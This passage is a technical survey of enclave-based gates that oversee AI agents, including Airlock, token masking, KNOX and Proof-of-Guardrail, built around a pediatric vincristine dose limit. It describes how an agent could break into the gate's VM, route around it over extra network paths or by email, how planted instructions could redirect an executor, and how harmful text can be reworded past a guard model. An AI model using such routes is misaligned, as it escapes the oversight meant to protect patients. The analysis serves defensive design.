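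None of this would enforce the vincristine limit by itself. Airlock's network policy covers where a request goes and whether it fetches or submits data. An order for 1.5 sent to the approved pharmacy satisfies both rules. The hospital would have to add a dose check. This could go in the gate's VM, since the gate already has to read requests to replace the credentials in them. Abdollahi and colleagues say Airlock can be combined with policies on tool calls.

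### What survives a break-in

Airlock's design assumes that the agent will take over its own VM, including the kernel. Even then, the gate applies its policy to all file and network requests, and the agent can't read the real credentials or change the records. The host can't read or alter traffic between the two VMs or impersonate either one, even if it cooperates with the agent.

To get further, the agent has to find a flaw in the gate's VM. The programs that imitate the agent's disk and network connection now run there, so a flaw that would usually let the agent into the host could let it into the gate instead. Airlock gives the agent only two imitated devices, far fewer than an ordinary virtual machine has. But by default, for speed, one of them passes the agent's data directly to the Linux kernel in the gate's VM. A serious flaw in that part of the kernel could give the agent control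 of the whole gate.

The design therefore still does not meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyze completely. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of code, most of them in parts that must work correctly. The gate's VM also runs a full Linux kernel and the OpenShell supervisor. All this code is far less exposed than a serving stack that decodes video, but nobody could test it exhaustively.

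If an intruder does take over the gate's VM, the policy, the credentials and all later records are compromised too. The intruder can add false entries to the outside ledger but can't change or remove those already there. The only earlier records they can erase are those not yet in the ledger, which cover the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. Every HTTPS connection opened before the break-in is on record, because none could open until its entry was in the ledger.

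These records would be of limited use to an investigator because they describe connections, not their contents. The ledger would show that the agent contacted the pharmacy at a certain time but not what dose it ordered, and several orders could travel over one connection. The hospital would need the pharmacy's own records to find an overdose.

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and hardware or firmware failures. They don't promise that the service stays available, that the agent's output is correct, or that the agent won't misuse a service the policy lets it reach. They also leave open some covert channels, hidden paths that a compromised component deliberately uses to leak information.

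Stored data needs separate protection because a hostile host could otherwise replay an old copy of the gate's disk with the limit set to 1.5. The team's prototype adds ShieldFS, a file system that registers each new state with an outside service so that the gate can detect an outdated disk when opening it.

### What Airlock costs

The two VMs constantly notify each other that data is waiting. These signals normally go through the host, but Airlock's firmware delivers them directly, which cut the median round-trip time from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds.

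Moving large amounts of data became slower. Network-style connections between the agent and the gate carried 51 to 70 percent less data per second than connections between two programs in a single VM. Small messages were slightly faster than before, with a 64-byte message and its reply taking 30.9 microseconds instead of 35.3. A drug order is a small message, so the loss of bandwidth would hardly matter to the pharmacy. Most file operations slowed by 14 percent or less, but throughput fell by 35 percent when the agent waited for each write to be saved to disk before continuing.

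The team also ran an agent on 12 realistic tasks, six times each. The average task took 85.7 seconds with the agent and gate in one confidential VM and 91.4 seconds with Airlock, 7 percent more. Adding the ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mostly because each new HTTPS connection waited about a quarter of a second. The agent spent most of its time waiting for the model, which hid much of the extra work. Chance also affected the results, since the agent took a different number of steps each time. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4 percent faster under Airlock, but the agent also took fewer steps in those runs.

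All these timings come from a Radxa Rock 5B+, an inexpensive development board that imitates Arm CCA in software because its chip lacks the hardware for it. Abdollahi and colleagues write that no commercial CCA processor was available to them, although their conclusion names NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as capable of running the design. They expect real hardware to be faster because it could deliver signals from the disk and network card without involving the host. The tests measured speed and checked that the functions work, but did not include attempts to break Airlock, so the case for its security rests on the team's analysis of the design.

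### What it costs to run the model in an enclave

The model in these tests ran at OpenAI, outside both VMs. If the gate or the verifier requires the model to run in an enclave too, that adds further overhead.

Enclaves on Intel server processors slow a model fairly little if it fits on one processor. *Confidential LLM Inference*, a study from ETH Zurich, ran Llama 2 models in enclaves and found that throughput fell by less than 10 percent and latency rose by less than 20 percent. Part of that overhead came from virtualization rather than security, since an ordinary virtual machine already added 2 to 5 percent. With two processors, the overhead of TDX rose to between 12 and 24 percent, partly because the hardware encrypts all data moving between them.

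Results for GPUs vary more. The same study found a loss of 4 to 8 percent on NVIDIA's H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two other models on a rented H100 and reported throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent relative to the slower, confidential speed. Relative to the ordinary run, the losses were 15.0 and 17.5 percent. The first token also took 22 to 28 percent longer to arrive.

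The workload explains some of the variation. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty on the newer H200 shrinks as the server handles more requests together and as inputs get longer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, whose authors work at Confidential.ai, traces the penalty on the B200 to its sources and finds that the serving software matters even more. A well-tuned system lost about 1 to 3 percent of its throughput, while standard serving software lost 30 to 40 percent on the same hardware.

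The main reason is the way the processor gives the GPU its work. Each submission takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because the command channel is encrypted. In one test, vLLM made about 185 submissions for every step of text generation, which adds

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that otherwise takes 4.5 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this by recording a whole series of operations and submitting it at once. In a synthetic test, that reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. Standard SGLang had a different problem. Confidential mode forced it to finish copying each token back to the processor before it could continue, and a patch that moved this copying into the background brought the loss below 1 percent.

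When a model spans several GPUs, the encrypted traffic between them causes a delay that software can't remove. The delay occurs mostly while the model reads the input, so it takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. On eight GPUs, the performance loss was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048. A hospital assistant that reads a patient's record and writes a brief order would be near the higher figure.

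### The five adversaries and the three placements

The table lists what each adversary would have to do to take control of the gate.

| Adversary | Host software separates gate and workload | Gate and workload share one confidential VM | Gate has its own confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Break into the workload, then out of its sandbox | Break into the workload, then perhaps take over the guest kernel | Break into the workload, then into the gate's VM |
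| Author of a malicious model file | Get the file loaded, then break out of the sandbox | Get the file loaded, then perhaps take over the guest kernel | Get the file loaded, then break into the gate's VM |
| Intruder in the serving process | Break out of the sandbox | Nothing more if the gate is in the same process; otherwise, usually take over the guest kernel | Break into the gate's VM |
| Dishonest operator | Nothing more, because it controls the host | Exploit a flaw in any software in the VM, or defeat the hardware | Exploit a flaw in the gate's VM or the firmware, or defeat the hardware |
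| Model acting as an agent | Break out of the sandbox | Take over the guest kernel, or use permissions that let it edit the gate | Break into the gate's VM |

Running the gate and the model in the same confidential VM makes the gate much harder for a dishonest operator to defeat than an ordinary sandbox would, but it can make the gate easier for everyone else to defeat. A hospital that runs the assistant on its own trusted servers might be better off with a well-configured sandbox than with a shared enclave. If it rents servers from a company it distrusts, that company would at least have to find a flaw to defeat a gate in the shared enclave.

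Separate confidential VMs are the strongest choice in every row, provided the gate's VM is harder to break into than the workload's. That would no longer be true if the operator moved the video decoder or the chat templates to the gate's side.

### Why the gate must control every exit

The table covers only attempts to take over the gate, but an adversary may be able to bypass it instead. Suppose the hospital gives the gate its own confidential VM but leaves a network card in the serving stack's VM so that it can download updates. An intruder in the serving stack could use that card, and any credentials stored in that VM, to send an order for 1.5 directly to the pharmacy. The order would bypass the gate, and the child would receive twice the permitted dose. The gate's memory would still be intact, its attestation report genuine and its log free of violations.

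The enclave protects only what is inside the gate's VM, so the designer has to establish complete mediation separately. *Kairos* assumes complete mediation, while Airlock enforces much of it in firmware. This also makes it easier to check, because Airlock's verifier can read the permitted memory connections in an attestation report, whereas *Governed MCP* had to search an operating system for paths around its gate.

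If the agent finds another route to the network, keeping the credentials on the gate's side still protects against unauthorized orders but not against leaks. An intruder doesn't need the hospital's credentials to publish a patient's record.

Every device added to the workload can open another route around the gate. Current NVIDIA GPUs, for example, need a staging buffer in memory that the host can access. Airlock forbids such sharing, so these GPUs couldn't work in the agent's VM without changes. Intel and AMD have developed ways to connect a device directly to a confidential VM, but *EnclaveX* reports that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs did not yet support them. For now, a hospital could run the model in another confidential VM that the agent reaches through the gate. That VM would need the same restrictions, or a compromised serving stack could bypass the gate through the VM's own network connection.

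The gate can also run on a separate processor. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor and software. The card is on the server's only path to the model. It decrypts the agent's traffic, checks requests against written rules, and keeps working if an intruder takes over the host. To enforce the vincristine limit, the card would also have to be on the only path to the pharmacy, because the agent can change a dose after the model has proposed it. Abdollahi and colleagues consider moving Airlock's gate to such a card, provided that no independent path bypasses it.

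Some routes around the dose check use connections that the gate allows. If the policy lets the assistant send email and the pharmacy accepts orders by email, an emailed order for 1.5 can get past a gate that checks doses only in the ordering system. Airlock would allow the connection and record it. The hospital would have to check doses in emails as well, or have the pharmacy stop accepting emailed orders.

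## Gates that check tokens and tool calls inside an enclave

A gate that nobody can tamper with or bypass still has to distinguish permitted orders from forbidden ones. Two designs from 2026 do this inside an enclave, at different points. Sharma's Ethical Hyper-Velocity, the source of the vincristine example, controls which tokens the model can write. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) checks each complete tool call the model proposes against a plan made in advance.

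### How a mask removes the overdose

Ethical Hyper-Velocity starts from a policy written as a grammar, which is a set of rules that define the valid orders. A compiler turns the grammar into a finite automaton. This is a list of states, with a table that shows which tokens are allowed in each state and which state each of them leads to. Before every new token, the gate does three things:

1. It follows the tokens written so far through the table, and denies the order if one of them has no entry.
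2. It looks up which tokens may come next.
3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, as described earlier.

Suppose the assistant has written an order up to the dose, and only three continuations have any real chance. Their scores are 3 for "1.5", 1 for "0.75" and 0 for "escalate", which hands the case to a human. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities before masking. Masking "1.5" removes 20.09 from the sum, so the remaining exponentials are divided by 3.72.

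| Token | Score | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.844 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.114 | 0.731 |
| escalate | 0 | 0.042 | 0.269 |

The score has to be minus infinity because any finite penalty would leave some chance of the model outputting the overdose. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026), which applies masks to database queries, makes the same point.

A real model would probably write "1.5" as several tokens, such as "1", "." and "5", so a list of forbidden tokens wouldn't be enough. The automaton handles this by tracking the position in the number. After "0.7" it can allow "5" and forbid "6". Its limit must also match the units in the order. The dose limit is per square meter of body surface, so if the order states plain milligrams, the automaton for a child of 0.8 square meters needs a limit of 0.6 milligrams.

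A gate on the tool call would deny an order for 1.5, and somebody could look into the denial, whereas masking turns the same mistake into a valid order. In the example, the assistant strongly favored 1.5, but the most likely result is an order for 0.75 that looks normal. If the assistant favored 1.5 because it had misread the child's record, 0.75 may also be wrong.

The mask can also distort the choice among valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. The model is equally likely to write any string, so each valid string should appear one time in 17. But the mask checks only the next token. It allows either first digit, so the model starts with 0 half of the time, and the mask then allows only zeros. As a result, half of all outputs are 00000. Özgü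 and colleagues trained a small correction that estimates how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. On average it cut the distortion by a factor of four to five, and it never took more than 1.25 times as long as plain masking.

### An untrusted GPU can still choose among permitted orders

A dishonest operator can tamper with the scores supplied by a GPU outside the enclave. But if the enclave masks those scores and then draws the token, the mask removes "1.5" no matter how high the operator raises its score. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves a general version of this for systems that add learned adjustments to the scores. If the mask is applied last, every completed output fits the grammar, whatever the adjustments were. The proof doesn't depend on where the adjustments come from, so it also covers those made by an attacker.

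The operator can still change the scores of the permitted tokens. If it lowers "escalate" from 0 to −10, the probability of "0.75" becomes

exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(−10)) ≈ 0.99998

Cases like this one now almost never go to a human, down from more than a quarter of the time. The operator could also raise "escalate" to 12, which would send nearly every case to a human and overload the staff. In both attacks, every output is one the gate permits, and the gate's log contains no errors. The gate limits which outputs are possible, but whoever controls the scores can choose among them.

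This gap is particularly serious for Sharma's design because an operator who controls the scores can disable escalation to a human. Sharma acknowledges that a dose within the limit can still harm a child, for example through an interaction with another drug, and relies on escalation for such cases.

One remedy is to recompute the output on a trusted machine. Language models normally pick tokens at random, so two correct runs can differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this variation by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its randomness. A common sampling method adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With a shared seed, the noise is the same on both machines, so they should pick the same token unless small rounding differences change which total is highest. In the paper's tests, more than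 98 percent of tokens matched, and the remaining differences were small enough that the method could detect a model compressed to 4-bit precision within 300 tokens.

The seed is essential for verifying how the provider chose the tokens. Methods that instead check a fingerprint of the model's internal activations can't verify this, because a dishonest provider could write any text it wanted, run the genuine model over it and obtain a valid fingerprint.

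Recomputing gives the hospital limited protection. Karvonen and colleagues combine evidence from many tokens because a single token usually provides too little. Their method would probably detect an operator who suppressed every escalation, but one who did so for a single child would be harder to catch. The check also runs after the model has answered, so the pharmacy would have to hold each order until the result arrived.

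The trusted machine must also reproduce the sampling software's behavior exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that some programs skip the random draw when filtering leaves only one token. If the trusted machine doesn't also skip it, the two programs will use different random numbers for later tokens. A mask often leaves only one permitted token, so this mismatch could occur regularly in a masked system.

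Exact replay would give stronger evidence, because it would reveal if the operator had changed even one token. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs in which the prompts, scores and tokens matched to the last bit. An older A100 gave slightly different scores, so the verifier needs the same type of GPU as the operator. The hospital could instead bring the GPU into the enclave, though this would be slower, as described earlier.

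### Where the masking happens

All of this assumes that the enclave on the main processor does the masking, but Sharma's paper is inconsistent about where masking happens. One passage lists it among the functions that run in the enclave's memory. Another places it on the GPU, outside the processor's protections, with the enclave sending masks ahead of time.

Ordinary serving software applies the mask to the scores on the GPU, as the code in vLLM's *structured outputs* does after copying the mask there. A good reason to do this is that the mask is much smaller than the scores. It needs one bit per vocabulary token, which for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens comes to about 16 kilobytes per request, according to AWS. If each score has 32 bits, the scores take 32 times as much space, and applying the mask elsewhere would mean copying them off the GPU for every generated token. Sending the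 mask takes so little time that storing masks on the GPU in advance is rarely worth the memory, according to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026).

But if an untrusted GPU applies the mask, the operator can ignore it and return "1.5". This bypasses the gate completely, which is far worse than steering the choice among permitted doses.

The enclave can prevent this by looking up each returned token in the automaton before releasing anything. Sharma's algorithm already comes close, because it follows all the earlier tokens through the table at every step. If that code runs in the enclave, it will detect a forbidden token one step late, so only the last token of an order would need an additional check. The operator could still steer the choice of tokens, but could no longer get an overdose through.

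### What Sharma tested

The evidence for Ethical Hyper-Velocity is a model check, in which a program explores every state that a simplified description of the system can reach. Sharma's description has one agent, up to five policy versions and three actions: a safe dose, an unsafe dose and an escalation. The program found 324 distinct states, and the gate did not permit the unsafe dose in any of them.

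This is useful evidence about the logic of updates and disconnections, but it covers little of what could go wrong with a dose. The description labels the unsafe dose as unsafe from the start, so the check shows that the gate denies whatever it has recognized as unsafe but doesn't test whether the automaton recognizes 1.5 as unsafe. The check also leaves out concurrent agents and conflicting policy updates. It assumes a sound processor, which flaws such as StackWarp in AMD chips can undermine.

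Gates can make errors when recognizing the forbidden text. Arjmandi found through randomized testing that a cache in GRID could return one database's permitted words in response to a request for another database. In a hospital, a similar error could cause a gate to apply a mask stored before the limit changed.

Sharma aims for less than a millisecond per check but has not measured it. Results from other systems suggest that masking itself can be that fast. Arjmandi measured a median of 3.6 to 6.7 microseconds to compute a mask, depending on the model's vocabulary. On an H100 handling 32 requests together, GRID added 1.51 percent to the time per token. However, the slowest one percent of masks took more than 5 milliseconds. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested masks for tool calls and stayed within 6 percent of unconstrained speed. Their system also compiles a new grammar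 in about 10 milliseconds, while its predecessor needed more than a second. Compile time matters because every policy change produces a new grammar. None of these measurements comes from an enclave.

The larger delay is in the updates. Sharma's gate adopts a new policy only at fixed intervals, which are 60 seconds long in the clinical case, so a new limit can wait for up to 59 seconds. With 500,000 recommendations an hour, the number made under the old limit could reach

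500,000 / 3,600 × 59 ≈ 8,194

If 0.03 percent of these exceed the new limit, as in Sharma's original calculation, two or three children receive an overdose, compared with 50,400 under the 14-day process. The drop from 168 million recommendations is a factor of about 20,500, which is closer to four orders of magnitude than the five Sharma describes, but it would still be an enormous improvement.

An authorized issuer can force an urgent update, which should take less than a second. An attacker who blocks the update signal keeps the old limit in force until the interval ends. The gate switches an order in progress to a new automaton only if the text so far is valid under it. The new automaton rejects an order that already reads "1.", so the gate must either abandon the order or let it finish under the old limit.

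### What a gate can't know halfway through an order

A mask must allow or block each token before the rest of the output exists. Arjmandi shows where this fails in SQL, the standard language for database queries. A query names columns before the tables they come from. If a user may read the column "name" in one table but not in another, the mask can't apply that rule when the word appears. GRID therefore checks such rules on the finished query.

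A drug order can have the same problem. If the dose comes before the drug's name, the gate must allow "1.5" because that dose may be correct for other drugs. When the name comes next, the gate can only block "vincristine", which would force the assistant to order 1.5 of something else. The hospital can avoid this by requiring the drug's name first. For rules that depend on several parts of an order, checking the completed order is usually simpler.

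### Matching each tool call to a plan

KNOX checks complete tool calls. Duddu and colleagues designed it for regulatory sandboxes, the controlled test environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. A company would run its AI agent in KNOX, and regulators would examine a signed record of what the agent did.

The design divides the agent's work between two language models. The planner sees only the user's request and writes an ordered list of tool calls. The executor carries out the list. It reads web pages, emails and other outside material along the way, and any of these may contain malicious instructions. A monitor stands between the executor and the tools. When the executor proposes its next call α, the monitor compares its hash with the hash of the planned call e_j at that position:

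H(α) = H(e_j)

The call must match the plan in its tool, parameters and place in the list. If the plan contains an order for 0.75 and a malicious document causes the executor to order 1.5, the hashes differ and the monitor blocks the call.

This works because the planner finishes before the system reads the malicious document. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) explains that in such designs, outside text can fill in values but can't add new actions. It also notes that developers have so far applied these designs only to simple settings with a small, well-defined set of actions.

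KNOX is stricter than that because its hash also covers the values, so the planner has to know every value in advance. But the right dose depends on the child's body surface area, which may be in a record that the executor hasn't read yet. Either the doctor would have to include the body surface area in the request, or the system would have to plan again after reading the record, which would expose the planner to whatever the record contains. Duddu and colleagues accept that the monitor will block some harmless actions, because regulators can use the share of blocked actions as evidence about the agent. That is reasonable in a test environment, but a hospital can't accept blocked orders just because they provide evidence about the agent.

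A matching hash also proves only that the executor followed the plan. If the planner uses last month's limit and plans a dose of 1.5, the executor orders 1.5 and the hashes still match. KNOX would need a separate dose check to prevent this.

### System calls and legal questions

A tool can do harm without making another tool call. A program that the executor starts can open files or network connections through system calls (requests to the operating system), and the monitor doesn't track what happens inside a running tool. KNOX therefore compiles a list of permitted system calls for each request, based on the tools in the plan. If no planned tool needs the network, the list contains no network calls. KNOX enforces the list with three Linux features, which filter system calls by type, restrict which files the executor can reach, and limit how many processes it can start and how large its files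 can grow.

The attestation doesn't prove that these filters were in place. Intel's hardware signs a measurement of the operating system at startup, and KNOX installs the filters later, separately for each request. A regulator can see which calls the list permitted but can't tell from the hardware's signature whether the kernel enforced the list. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding the filters to a measurement that the processor updates while the machine runs. Elsewhere they write that verifiers can confirm the kernel's enforcement, but that would be true only after this change.

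KNOX uses a language model as a judge to check legal compliance. The monitor reduces each action to five facts: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what basis the sender shares it. The judge compares these facts with the text of the EU's privacy law, GDPR, and the US health privacy law, HIPAA. For example, a hospital's agent might send a patient's lab results to an insurer to arrange payment. If the recipient were a marketing company instead, different rules would apply. The judge classifies the action as compliant, non-compliant or outside the law's scope. The monitor blocks non-compliant actions and leaves those outside the scope for a person to review.

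A fourth check stops the run when it exceeds a time or resource limit, or when someone outside sends a stop signal.

### A record that nobody can quietly edit

KNOX records every action and verdict in a hash chain, as Airlock does. Each record i has a measurement m_i, which is the hash of its contents, and a sequence number seq_i. The chain value is

c_i = H(c_(i−1) ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i)

where ‖ joins the values end to end and c_0 is the hash of an empty input. If somebody changes record 3 so that a dose of 1.5 reads 0.75, then m_3 changes, and so do c_3 and every value after it up to the last, c_N. Deleting or reordering records also changes c_N.

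The chain alone doesn't show who made it, since anyone can invent records and compute matching hashes. At the end of the run, the hardware therefore produces a single signature for the whole run, covering c_N and a second hash of how the work branched among several agents. A regulator recomputes both hashes from the records and compares them with the signed values.

GRID keeps a finer chain, with one record for every token. Arjmandi replayed 1,000 outputs from these records and got identical masks each time, and the system detected all the tampering in the test. GRID's fastest mode works only with this record-keeping switched off.

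KNOX signs its record at the end of a run, so a crash or shutdown erases everything recorded up to that point. An operator who sees a run going badly could switch the machine off and call it a crash. Airlock's gate is less exposed to this because it sends its records to an outside ledger during the run. KNOX does sign the plan before execution starts, so regulators could require operators to submit each signed plan immediately and then ask for the matching record.

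### How KNOX performed

Duddu and colleagues tested the checks on 400 cases, ten for each of 40 sets of tools such as Gmail, Slack and a command terminal. The simulated tools returned placeholder answers. Three models served as executor, working alone or in groups on up to six tasks. The test of the legal judge used 150 of the cases, half of them violations.

| Check | Method | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
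|---|---|---|---|
| Planned tool calls | Compare hashes | 100% | 100% |
| System calls | Compare with a list | 100% | 100% |
| Stop conditions | Test for a limit or signal | 100% | 100% |
| Privacy law | Ask a language model | 81.8–100% | 90–96% |

The perfect scores are unsurprising because different calls almost never have the same hash. They show that the software applies its rules correctly, but they show little about how often requiring an exact match would interfere with useful work. One reason is that the team scored the first two checks only when the executor attempted something outside the plan.

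The legal judge, which was the same model in every test, caught every violation when the executor was Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 14B but missed 18.2 percent with Gemma 3 12B. A regulator who had tested the judge with only one of the first two executors would have thought it never missed a violation.

In a separate test of 100 forbidden system calls, KNOX stopped 74 percent with only its monitor running. That included every call that passed through the monitor, but only 48 percent of those made inside a running tool. With the filters also on, KNOX stopped all 100. The filters, which the hardware's signature does not cover, therefore provided about a quarter of the protection.

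The four checks together added less than 0.1 percent to the running time with a single agent and at most 0.42 percent with several. The hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds. These figures exclude the general slowdown from running in an enclave and the time the judge needs to reach its verdict. Before the added overhead, runs with the legal check took 29 to 231 seconds, while runs that only compared hashes took 6 to 117 seconds. The judge probably accounts for part of that difference.

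### What KNOX assumes about the model

KNOX defends against an attacker who plants instructions in material the executor reads. Its threat model also includes a hostile host, but not a malicious model, because Duddu and colleagues assume that the planner and executor are ordinary public models from trustworthy sources.

A malicious planner could defeat the main check by writing the overdose into the plan, which the monitor would then enforce.

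KNOX's monitor and system-call filters would constrain a malicious executor, but the monitor runs in the same confidential VM as the planner and executor. As described earlier, an attacker who takes over the guest kernel therefore also controls the gate. The filters make a takeover harder because they normally deny the calls a program would use to interfere with other processes or load code into the kernel, but the executor could still exploit a kernel flaw through a permitted call. KNOX could remove the weakness of a shared kernel by giving the monitor its own confidential VM, as Airlock does.

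### Form and meaning

The masks, hashes and lists in these designs all check form, meaning the text of an action or the type of a system call. The same input always gets the same verdict, and a proof can cover every possible input, but the proof is only about form. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that masking guarantees what the software can emit but doesn't make the result semantically correct.

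A well-formed order can still be harmful. The assistant might order 0.75 for the wrong child, or for a child who takes another drug that makes vincristine more toxic. It could also place two orders for 0.75 within an hour. Each is within the limit, but together they deliver the dose the limit was meant to prevent.

Developers can turn some of these problems into exact checks if they anticipate them. A gate that stores earlier orders can add up the doses, and one with access to the medication list can check for known interactions. Each addition requires more data from a trusted source and more code in a mechanism that Anderson wanted to be small enough to test completely.

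A language model that judges meaning can catch problems that no written rule covers. It might flag an order that looks odd given a note in the child's record, even though every number is allowed. But nobody can prove what it will decide in the next case, and carefully worded text may mislead it. KNOX reduces that risk by giving the model five facts about the action, but the model then depends on those facts being true. If an agent claims to be sharing lab results for payment purposes but is actually selling them, the model can apply the law correctly and still permit the sale.

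The two kinds of check work best if neither can overrule the other's refusal. KNOX permits an action only when every check that applies has passed. In the hospital, the judge would examine only orders that the exact check had found within the limit. A mistake by the judge could delay a good order or let through one that was bad for another reason, but it could not let through a dose above the limit.

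## What a signed proof that the gate ran does and does not show

A pharmacy or patient using the assistant over a network sees its answer but not the gate. Ordinary attestation shows which program an enclave loaded, but not whether a particular answer went through that program. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces a signed proof for individual answers. The adversary is a developer who offers an AI agent as an online service, advertises a safety check, and then skips it or quietly weakens it. Users can't inspect the agent because the developer keeps its instructions secret.

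### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

The developer publishes a wrapper program, f, which contains the gate and its settings. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through f. Producing and checking a proof takes five steps:

1. The enclave loads f and records its measurement, m.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the enclave. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so the agent can stay secret.
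3. A user sends an input x, and the agent produces a response r under the gate's control.
4. The wrapper requests a signed statement that contains m and the hash d = H(x, r).
5. The user checks the signature, compares m with the measurement of the public source code, and compares d with a hash of the question and answer.

If m matches, the user knows which program ran. Anyone can read that program's code and confirm that it computes d only for responses that have been through the gate, so a matching d shows that this answer went through it. Suppose a hospital's supplier used such a wrapper with the vincristine limit of 0.75 built in. If the supplier changed a dose in the answer to 1.5, d would no longer match, and raising the limit in the wrapper would change m.

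Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model. The system runs in AWS Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon's hypervisor provides the isolation, so users have to trust Amazon. The enclave protects them only from the developer who rents the machine. Confidential VMs aim to protect users from the cloud provider as well.

### What the tests found

The team tampered with a line of the gate's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's checks detected all 210 changes. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes, so the result mainly shows that the software makes the comparisons correctly. None of these trials tried to get harmful text past a working gate.

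Running in the enclave made each step 25 to 38 percent slower, mostly because of encryption and the proxies that carry network traffic.

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the response in the content-safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the response in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

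Producing each signed statement added 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took the user about 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, because the enclave has to keep its whole software environment in memory. The difference, about $138 instead of $7.50 over 30 days, would matter little to a hospital but might matter to a hobbyist running a free chatbot.

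### When the gate runs correctly and is still wrong

The content-safety gate was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Its recall on unsafe content was 0.54, meaning that it caught 54 percent of the unsafe messages. Its precision was 0.59, so 41 percent of the messages it flagged were actually safe. The F1 score combines the two figures:

2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

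This gate would let 46 out of 100 unsafe messages through, and each could come with a valid proof that the gate ran. The fact-checking gate, Loki, caught 81 percent of false statements but rejected 39 percent of true ones.

Because the gate is public, a dishonest developer can run a private copy and keep rewording harmful text until the gate accepts it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users and still presents a valid proof. They warn developers not to advertise proof of execution as proof of safety. They also suggest that users insist on gates the research community has tested, since most users can't judge a gate from its code.

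The warning matters much less for an exact rule such as the dosage limit, which no rewording can get around.

Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave in these tests. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a commercial service that forwards requests to model providers. The proof therefore covers the call and what the wrapper did with the reply, but not the model that produced the verdict. A provider could have substituted a cheaper model or returned "safe" every time, and the proof would still have been valid. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine service, but they leave users to decide whether to trust that service. The developer could extend the proof to the guard model by running it in an attested enclave too, with the drawbacks described earlier.

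The private agent is another weak point because it enters the enclave after the measurement. If it can run commands there, it may exploit a flaw in the wrapper to get around the gate. Jin and colleagues propose letting the developer load only written instructions that can't run as code.

Finally, the signature covers only what the wrapper puts into the hash. The full design includes the user's question, but the team's demonstration, a chatbot on Telegram, left it out. Without the question in the hash, a developer could take a signed "Yes, that dose is fine" from a conversation about a dose of 0.75 and present it as the answer to a question about 1.5. Similarly, if the assistant places an order through a tool call and then writes "Order placed", the hash covers that message but not the dose, so a proof meant for the pharmacy would have to include the order itself.

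### Settings that load after the measurement

Settings can also enter an enclave after the measurement, and an audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing showed the damage this can do. The service summarizes users' messages inside enclaves so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, can't read them. One confidential VM coordinates the work, a second runs the language model, and a third, called the Output Guard, checks the quality of the model's output. A dosage gate in its own VM would rely on the same kind of attestation.

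Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high severity, when it audited the service before launch. Meta fully resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four, including two of the high-severity ones. The eight it left unresolved were all rated low or informational. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, NCC Group listed 21 vulnerabilities in a separate audit.

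One high-severity flaw was in how the VMs read their settings. The host supplied a disk of configuration files that the measurement didn't cover. One file could set environment variables (named values that programs read when they start), and certain variables make a program load additional code. Anyone who could change the disk could therefore run code inside the enclave with full privileges while the attestation remained valid. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables and restricts the length and characters of their values.

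A second flaw involved the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs during startup. The host supplied the tables and the measurement didn't cover them, so a hostile host could use them to change the VM's memory. Meta installed a new bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) that compares the tables with an expected hash, and that hash is now part of the measurement.

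Either flaw would let a dishonest operator rewrite a dosage gate without changing its measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* concludes that developers should either measure every piece of data an enclave loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

This also applies to the vincristine limit. If the limit is part of the measured program, each change produces a new measurement, and the pharmacy has to update the measurement it expects. If the gate loads the limit later, the measurement stays the same but no longer shows which limit is in force. The gate would then need to accept only limits signed by an authorized issuer and include a hash of the current limit in each signed statement.

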